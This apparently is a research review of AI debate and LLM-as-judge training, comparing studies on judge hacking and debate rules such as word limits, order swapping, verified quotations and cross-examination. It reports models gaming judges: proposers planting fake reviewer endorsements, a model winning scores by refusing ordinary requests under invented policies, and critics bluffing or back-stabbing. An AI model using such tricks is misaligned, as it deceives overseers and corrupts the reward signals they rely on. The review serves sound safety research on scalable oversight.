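These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the three-judge panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers. Unanimity is the strictest voting rule, but it helps only if at least one judge detects the error. Training directly against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers to 73%. The wrong answers that fooled the original judge were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. They became shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the result.

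A judge without a reference answer can solve the problem itself and compare results, or it can check whether the proposed answer looks correct. The second is easier and usually works. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone. Yet even when told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. That rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, although it could see the proposed answer throughout. The proposed answer seems to have acted as an anchor, much as an early fact can for a person.

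Making the judge commit to its own answer first is a simple remedy, but it requires a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so f can be no higher than its own error rate on those problems. On programming tasks, committing first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters and slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. This limits the remedy's use in debate, which is meant for judges that can't solve the problem themselves. The remedy also requires answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out most essays and research plans.

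When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the failure appeared in only three of five runs. Zhou also compares the set-up to consultancy and leaves open whether an opponent would expose the errors.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are harder to fool when they reason before scoring, using requests that have no checkable answer. They chose a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some by scoring at once and others by reasoning first. They trained other models to earn high scores from these small judges, and used the gold-standard judge to check those models' responses.

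Models trained with judges that didn't reason earned almost perfect scores from their own judge, while their ratings from the gold standard kept falling. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned, the gold standard's ratings kept rising, steeply so after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

One model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, learned to earn high ratings by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as excellent work. It did so consistently in the 100 responses the researchers inspected. New instructions aimed at this trick did not stop it from misleading the gold-standard judge. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, ranking it above Gemini 2.5. Models trained from two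 other starting points did less well on that benchmark, so the trick does not always carry over.

Ordinary tests of the judges didn't predict the effects of training against them. On existing responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but training against the two produced very different behaviour. The study also shows the risk of using one AI judge to check another, because a high rating from the gold standard could mean that a response is good or that it exploits a weakness both judges share.

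No critic took part in this training. A critic could have told the judge that the response was a refusal, which a human reader would have seen immediately. Whether that would have helped depends on how the judge treats criticism. Some judges accept it without checking, and trained critics can learn to exploit those judges.

### How AI and human biases compare

AI judges share some biases with people. Both often prefer answers stated assertively, even wrong ones, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, and Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. The overlap is partly due to training, since judges trained on human ratings pick up the biases in those ratings, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. The same paper cites evidence that people can be more biased than AI judges.

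Other biases differ between AI judges and people in strength or even direction. The people who judged detective stories for Liu and colleagues seemed to favour the first speaker and, if anything, the wordier side. The newest models hardly react to the order of two answers, and they penalise padding. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. In a debate, such a judge would penalise a debater for admitting a weak point. AI judges and people can also mean different things by the same simple rating. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated strongly with the actual length of its responses (0.87), while human ratings correlated much less (0.44).

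Whether to correct an AI judge's bias depends on how the judge is used. If it sets rewards, every bias is a defect. If it stands in for people while researchers test a debate protocol, it should make the mistakes that people make. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that when the aim is to match people, corrections should be relative to human preferences. For example, if people also favor long answers, removing that bias from the model would make its judgments better but less like those of the people it stands in for.

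Models may still be useful for finding tactics to try on people, since the manipulated debates that shifted human verdicts in the detective study had first passed a screening by AI models. But the researchers didn't show people any of the versions that failed, so we can't tell from the study how well an AI judge predicts what will sway a person. In Rahman and colleagues' study, giving GPT-4o human personas did not make it judge more like people.

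Agreement among several AI judges doesn't show that they can replace human judges either. In the study of 25 models, AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same responses did not. Comparing the AI judges only with one another would not have revealed this difference. Researchers need human verdicts on the same debates to find out whether a model can replace people in a debate experiment. These should include debates designed to exploit weaknesses that only the model or only people may have.

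## What happens when debaters are trained against a biased judge?

When a proposer is trained against a biased judge, a critic can expose the proposer's tricks before the judge rewards them, but it can also learn tricks of its own. The two main experiments, both from 2026, found evidence of both effects. With a weak judge, proposals improved more with a critic than without one, but the critics also learned to mislead the judge.

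### Earlier experiments with hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Two copies each defended a different answer to a comprehension question without seeing the other's argument. A program showed the judge which quotations really came from the story. Training made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this was because Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers.

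In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had first fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original model sided with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to debate through self-play. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for.

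The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training a consultant in a similar way brought no improvement. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant mostly repeated itself. The debaters' skills also carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests the consultants had adapted more to the quirks of one judge.

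Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. Both experiments assigned the models their answers, so they couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### The Gemini experiment

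Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

The judge's eight votes set the rewards for both roles. For each problem, the training system picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it from the same preceding text, and updated the model on that turn alone. The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, which had no critic, and with RLVR.

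On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% under RLVR. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% figure is imprecise. It combines three runs without a critic, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and a single RLVR run. If the true RLVR peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 75.9%, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

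Accuracy stayed near its peak when training included a critic, but without one it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. This matters more than the two-point difference because developers could stop a declining run at its best point only if they had correct answers to measure it against, and with those answers they wouldn't need an AI judge.

Slower training may explain part of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the benefit came from the critic. But the debaters don't seem to have stayed stable only because they were at an earlier stage of learning. When Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from nearby stages of training,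 they found that both had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held up after that.

### How a falling correlation reveals judge hacking

To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts have no relationship to correctness. In the invented example below, 60 of 100 answers are right.

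| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 60% | 0.58 |
| The proposer has learned to fool the judge | 58 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 88% | 0.33 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 20% | 0.41 |

The coefficient falls whichever side is fooling the judge. The acceptance rate, which is roughly the proposer's average reward, rises when the proposer is fooling the judge and falls when the other side is, so it isn't enough on its own to detect the problem.

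The MCC can fall without hacking, because it also depends on the share of answers that are right. If the judge in the first row kept the same error rates while that share rose from 60% to 75%, the MCC would fall from 0.58 to 0.54. A rise in accuracy can't explain the result without a critic, where the MCC kept falling even as accuracy declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

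### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write solutions containing fake comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic and endorsed its answer. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. The proposer wrongly assumed that the ninth letter would always come first, and got 128. It then wrote made-up reviews in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the reasoning correct. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer. Over the course of training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge never changed.

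In the reasoning-judge study by Liu and colleagues, the model that learned to refuse ordinary requests used a similar trick. It justified each refusal with an invented policy and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. In both cases, the model exploited the judge's tendency to treat text in the answer as a trustworthy evaluation.

These tricks work on almost any problem, so they are easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the RLVR model improved quickly on those problems but did worse on new ones. The model trained on the judge's verdicts kept more of its reward on new problems than the RLVR model did, but not more of its accuracy. A model might therefore learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then apply it everywhere.

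With a critic, the proposer stopped faking approval, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression by using a value that the variables could not produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

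The critic also attacked correct solutions. It quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won it a majority of the eight verdicts. In another debate, it accused the proposer of contradicting itself about geometric sequences, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the complaint. Even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions ended up attacking them.

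### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters. They compared having no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

Both the stability of the MCC and proposal accuracy were highest with the rebuttal and lowest without a critic. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because a single critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

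The rebuttal helped even though neither side became more honest. Critics facing the weakened judge bluffed constantly, making false accusations in bold and capitals. The proposer also used capitals in its rebuttal and accused the critic of misconduct. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than when it saw only the critique. In one debate, the critic cast doubt on a derivative without naming an error, the proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

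With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell about as fast as the normal judge's did with a critic alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than where it starts. This fits the idea that noise only slows learning, while bias misdirects it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a companion post to the paper by Elasky and colleagues, suggests why the weakened judge was so easy to bluff. In their experiments with untrained debaters, some judges treated criticism as a reason to check the answer, while others accepted it without checking. More capable judges were more likely to check. Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference in those experiments, but the post says they may still be useful in training. The Gemini results support that view, at least for a weak judge.

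### Why the critic needed a word limit

The Gemini results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit also applied to rebuttals, but not to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning.

In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

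They attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias towards longer text. That is plausible, but a long critique can also raise more objections than the judge can check, and the runs did not separate the two explanations. The difference matters when choosing a judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that five models from 2026 penalised padding, so a newer judge might not favour length alone, but it might still be swayed by twenty separate objections.

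Regardless of length, the critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard this advantage as partly desirable, because it forces the proposer to make its case as convincing as possible. But they found much of what the critics wrote superficial, including demands in capital letters that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

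The limit didn't eliminate this behaviour. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although proposal accuracy stayed stable. In these experiments, the limit that blocked judge hacking may also have blocked some valid criticism, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error in a long proof.

### Can training overcome instructions to mislead?

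Kenton and colleagues also tested prompts that tell debaters to mislead the judge. They instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started far lower than usual. Early in training it jumped to wrong answers without explanation, and sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction in its solution.

Training taught the proposer to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as with a normal prompt. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery came mainly from the reward rather than from debate. But the critic did keep the judge's verdicts reliable afterwards. Without one, a proposer facing the weakened judge first learned to solve the problems properly and then to hack the judge.

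In another test with the weakened judge, both debaters were told to mislead. The critic's task was to get right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as when both debaters had normal prompts.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a fairly mild test. The debaters had no goal of their own to protect, and solving the problem was probably an easier way to earn reward than defending a wrong answer. A model that had learned to pursue another goal might behave differently. Debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are really trying to win.

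### Alternatives that failed

Some simpler remedies did worse than RLAIF without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem. The proposer hacked the judge faster, because it learned more efficiently from the comparisons which features the judge favoured, including ones unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to recognise. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

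Two variants of debate, one that allowed draws and one with an untrained critic, also failed to beat the baseline in preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. In Gould and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, however, adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. They did not update the model, so their proposers had less opportunity to develop tricks that an untrained critic would miss. Neither experiment is large enough to settle whether training the critic is worth the risk that it learns to hack the judge.

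### Why truthful critics learned slowly

In the main experiment, the critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. To test whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the correct answers available and kept the proposer fixed. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and another when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument.

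The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The second improved only slowly, so the main difficulty seems to have been convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. They did not test either explanation.

The second critic's task was harder than the critic's usual one, because it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. The result still shows a weakness in the case for debate. If a critic can recognise an error but struggles to persuade the judge of it, being right helps the critic less than the 2018 proposal assumed. The critic may then get more reward by learning what alarms the judge.

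Mathematics may make this problem worse. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still lead to a correct answer. Even after finding a mistake in the reasoning, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem itself. In a task that rewards sound reasoning, pointing out the mistake could be enough.

### Better proposals and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which critics hacked the judge more openly. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. In the shorter format, the critic replied once to the proposal. The longer format added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

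With the weak judge, proposal accuracy rose in every condition. RLVR did best, and both forms of debate did better than training without a critic. When the judge was a copy of the debater model, the conditions were hard to tell apart, because that judge could distinguish right from wrong answers almost perfectly from the start.

The weak judge's verdicts got worse even as the proposals improved. In the longer format, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it increasingly rejected correct proposals. The stronger judge showed the same pattern, but the decline was slower and smaller.

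According to the transcripts, this happened because the critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling correct solutions incomplete or inadequate. In the longer format, it often began by agreeing that the proposal looked correct, then reversed itself in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy.

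They blame two features of the rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected the proposal, so it had no reason to be honest about correct proposals. It also had the advantage of speaking last in both formats. Because the same behaviour appeared with both judges, they expect it to recur with other models under the same rules. They suggest several changes, including a penalty for false critiques, but had not tested any.

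The evidence is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, although Wells and colleagues say their other runs were consistent. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, which may have favoured debate. The judge hacking is better supported than the advantage in accuracy, since it appeared with two judges and was clear in the transcripts.

### Why the two studies differ

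Both studies trained one model to play proposer and critic on mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues emphasise their finding that debate reduced judge hacking by the proposer, while Wells and colleagues emphasise that the critic increasingly hacked the judge.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition mathematics that the debaters often got wrong at first | Harder MATH problems, which the debaters could mostly solve |
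| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, with short private reasoning |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 600 words |
| Last speaker | The critic, or the proposer when there was a rebuttal | The critic |
| Verdicts during debate training | Remained reliable for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly rejected correct proposals |

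The word limit on the critic is the explanation with the most direct support, because Kenton and colleagues' own critics dominated when they had no limit. The critics in Wells and colleagues' study had several times as much space as Kenton and colleagues' word-limited critics, and they wrote two messages in the longer format.

Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues capped its private reasoning at 768 tokens. The cap created room for improvement, but it also made the set-up less like training a strong model on problems it can't yet solve.

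Task difficulty also affects the critic's incentive to deceive. Suppose 90% of proposals are right. A critic that exposes every wrong answer and concedes the rest earns an average reward of 0.10. If it also persuades the judge to reject a fifth of the right answers, its reward nearly triples to 0.28. When only 65% of proposals are right, the same deception raises its reward by just over a third, from 0.35 to 0.48. So as training improves the proposer, an honest critic earns less and false critiques become relatively more attractive.

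The strength of the judge probably mattered too. Flash Lite usually worked through the solution before deciding. Its instructions said that only the final answer counted and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct work. When Kenton and colleagues stopped Flash Lite from reasoning at length, their critics began to bluff much as those in the other study did. Wells and colleagues also had doubts about their judge's instructions, which offered three verdicts, and thought changing them might reduce the hacking.

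No experiment varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups. Rerunning the Qwen3 debates with a 100-word limit would be a simple first test. If the judge still rejected correct proposals more and more often, the word limit couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Does it matter if the critic is dishonest?

If developers deploy only the proposer, they might not need to care how the critic behaves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hold this view, but excessive hacking by the critic undermines their confidence in the method. The strongest evidence for their view is that proposals in Wells and colleagues' study kept improving while the verdicts got worse. The Gemini proposer also reached its usual peak when the critic had instructions to mislead.

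This works only while the judge still accepts right answers noticeably more often than wrong ones. Suppose a harsh critic has reduced the judge's acceptance rate to 10% for right answers and 2% for wrong ones. Right answers still earn more reward on average. But if the proposer makes eight attempts at a problem, four of them right, and the judge gives one verdict on each, it will reject all eight about 60% of the time. The attempts then earn the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the critic improves further, the few remaining acceptances may depend more on chance or style than on correctness. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the Gemini runs without a word limit.

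Developers may also struggle to tell how close they are to this point. If the judge starts accepting fewer proposals, the critic could be misleading the judge or the proposals could be getting worse, and without reference answers it is hard to tell which. Periodic tests on problems with known answers would help, provided the critic behaves the same way on those problems as on others.

Using one model as both proposer and critic adds another risk. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main reason for using debate is that rewarding bad behaviour in training may make a model misaligned more generally. But about half of the batch in their debate runs trained the critic, and some critics earned reward for bluffing and inventing quotations. The deployed proposer has the same weights as the critic. The dishonesty might stay confined to the critic's role, but we can't tell from the accuracy of the model's final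 answers to mathematics problems. Separate weights would reduce the risk but take twice the memory.

The argument is also strongest in mathematics, where a correct solution is usually the best protection against a hostile critic. A proposer writing a research plan might protect itself better by making vaguer claims, listing more caveats or avoiding ambitious ideas. The judge might reward such a plan because it gives the critic little to attack, even if it is less useful. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when a task has no clear right answer, and they name such tasks as a priority for future experiments.

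## Which debate rules can offset a known bias?

Some debate rules, such as swapping the speaking order, offset a judge's bias by letting both sides benefit from it equally. Others, such as checking quotations, stop debaters from exploiting it. A rule that offsets one bias may do nothing about another, so designers need to know which bias they face. They also have little evidence on how debaters adapt to these rules, because researchers have tried most of them only in debates between models they weren't training.

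### Simultaneous turns

A debater who writes second can answer the other side's latest argument. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage because, in each round, both debaters write after reading only the speeches from earlier rounds.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones. Four models debated 145 questions that have no right answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models, with 290 debates per pairing. The exception was the pairing of OpenAI's o3 with the much less persuasive Gemini 2.0 Flash.

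Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and the last word. But the second speaker may also have won partly because it had the better position. The first speaker chose its position after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its views, and models often abandoned those views to please this judge, even though the real judge had no such persona. The second speaker then received the other position, which may often have been the one that both models believed, and the study found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Haiku also tended to pick the same position on a given question whoever defended it, about 86% of the time in sequential debates. The study couldn't measure whether speaking second made verdicts less accurate, because the questions had no right answers.

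Simultaneous turns are practical in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used them with debaters who were each assigned an answer. Proposer-critic debate can't be fully simultaneous, because the critic needs an answer to criticise. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer answer first, then had the critic commit to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then wrote their speeches simultaneously, and neither could change position. This commitment might also prevent the "back-stab" that Wells and colleagues observed, in which a critic agreed with the proposer until its final turn, then disagreed.

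The main cost is delay. Debaters can't respond to each other until the second round, and nobody can respond to the last one.

### Swapping the speaking order

A judge may favour the speech that appears first on the page, even when neither debater has seen the other's speech. Swapping offsets this bias by having the judge read each debate in both orders. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, for debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. They found that AI judges sometimes reversed a verdict when the order changed, and that GPT-4 Turbo could be more than 98% confident in both of the opposing verdicts.

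As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing the true side are 0.5 when order has no effect. Speaking first adds 0.8, and speaking second subtracts 0.8:

P(true side wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5 ± 0.8))

The true side wins 79% of the time when it speaks first and 43% when it speaks second. Judging every debate in both orders cancels the advantage of speaking first. The true side then wins 61% of the time on average, close to the 62% it wins with a judge who has no order bias.

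Swapping works less well, or not at all, when the bias takes another form:

| Invented bias | True side first | True side second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Speaking first adds 0.8, speaking second subtracts 0.8 | 79% | 43% | 61% |
| Speaking first adds 3.0, speaking second subtracts 3.0 | 97% | 8% | 52% |
| Speaking second adds 1.2 for a false case but 0.4 for a true one | 33% | 71% | 52% |
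| Longer speeches add 0.8, and the false side always writes more | 43% | 43% | 43% |

When the order bias is very strong, swapping the order still treats the two sides equally, but the verdicts depend so much on order that they provide little information about the truth. Averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates would recover the full 62%, though this requires enough verdicts in each order to estimate both rates.

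In the fourth row, the bias depends on content, which could happen if false arguments benefit more from going unanswered. Swapping gives each side the last word equally often, but the false side gains more from having it. In the last row, the bias has nothing to do with order, so swapping has no effect. Swapping also wouldn't affect a bias caused by jargon or emotional language.

Swapping doesn't require designers to know which position the judge prefers. The people who judged the detective stories for Liu and colleagues seemed to favour the first speaker, while Haiku's verdicts favoured the second. A fixed correction based on one judge could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

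Swapping doubles the number of judgments. Choosing the order at random for each debate could avoid this during training. Neither method works well with sequential speeches, because the second speaker responds to what the first has just said, and reversing the text would make the exchange incoherent. Carro and colleagues instead reran their sequential debates with the other model opening. That isn't possible in proposer-critic debate, because the proposer always has to go first.

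### Length limits

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured the longer ones. For their main experiments, they requested 100 words and rejected speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. In consultancy, they let the single adviser write up to 300 words per round. The judge therefore read at most 900 words over three rounds in either format, so debate couldn't look better just because it supplied more text.

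A word limit removes the advantage of writing more than the opponent, but a debater can still fit many accusations into the allowed words. If a judge struggles with the number of objections rather than their length, designers could limit the number directly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics with no word limit came to dominate during training, but that result doesn't show which kind of limit would have worked best.

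The main drawback of a length limit is that a debater may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues list strong enough judges as one possible way to allow longer critiques without increasing judge hacking. Very short limits can also help a dishonest debater, who can use vague terms and later claim to have meant something else.

### Quotations checked against the source

Debaters can invent evidence when the judge has no way to check it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters put quotations from the story between special tags, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which quotations were verified.

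Khan and colleagues compared debates with arguments alone, quotations alone, and both. GPT-4 Turbo judged least accurately when it saw only arguments, because debaters could lie more easily. It judged most accurately with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer, but the researchers kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read.

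The rule also worked under mild optimisation. The researchers generated several versions of each speech, 16 in their main experiments, and kept the one that a model found most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, they used more verified quotations and judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, the same kind of selection made judges less accurate. Selecting speeches this way applies much weaker pressure than training, but the results suggest that checked evidence can make honest arguments more competitive.

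A similar program could have caught some of the judge hacking in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the proposer's solution. The full solution was available, so the quotations would have been easy to check. Catching the critics' false claims about arithmetic would have required a calculator or another program that could test the disputed step.

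Exact matching shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. A debater can still quote a sentence out of context or leave out a passage that contradicts it. The opponent then has to find the missing passage, and debaters weren't always good at this. When human judges got Khan and colleagues' debates wrong, the most common reason was that the debater arguing for the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. The method also needs a source that both sides accept, and many research questions don't have one.

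### Rebuttals and closing statements

A rebuttal should help the proposer when the critic makes a false accusation, but the evidence at first seems inconsistent.

Elasky and colleagues, who ran debates without training the debaters, found almost no benefit from rebuttals. In the pairings of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate in longer debates.

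When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal improved both the verdicts and the proposals, but it made no difference with their normal judge. Gould and colleagues simulated training by selecting the most convincing outputs and found that rebuttals helped on two of three tasks.

A rebuttal may help only when the critic misleads and the judge would otherwise believe the critic, which would explain these results. The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' debates mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones, so the proposer had few false accusations to correct. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics often bluffed, and the weakened judge tended to believe them. The normal judge checked more of the reasoning on its own, so it needed the proposer's reply less.

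If this explanation is right, rebuttals should become more useful as critics learn to mislead and less useful as judges improve. Researchers could test this by showing debates from several stages of a training run to judges of different strengths, with and without the rebuttal.

A rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, which it could use to make false claims. With simultaneous closing statements, neither side would have the last word, because each would write its final speech without seeing the other's. But either side could save a new accusation for its closing statement, when the other can no longer respond. Designers could forbid new claims. A program can check whether a quotation appeared earlier in the debate, but deciding whether an argument is new takes judgement, which introduces another source of error. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues tested simultaneous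 closings, so their value in training is unknown.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change the meaning of a claim after someone challenges it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed the rule at OpenAI in late 2019, using people as debaters, and describe it in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. An honest debater and a dishonest one argued over physics puzzles that tend to confuse non-experts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

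Early, loosely structured debates failed even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded by focusing each round on one disputed claim. They also limited arguments to 250 characters, but this left little room to define terms, and dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity.

One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. Cross-examination would work as follows.

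1. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows.
2. The honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.
3. A copy of the dishonest debater answers. It has seen the debate only up to the moment when it made the claim, so it doesn't know which part the honest debater will attack.
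4. If the copy says "the ice alone", the honest debater points out that this displacement can increase without making the tub overflow. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater points out that the air has escaped and hasn't sunk.
5. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Without the copy, the dishonest debater could wait to see which part its opponent attacked and then choose the more convenient meaning. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

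In the formal model of debate, cross-examination extends what a limited judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. The practical evidence for it is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues report that it seemed to help in several examples but give no accuracy figures.

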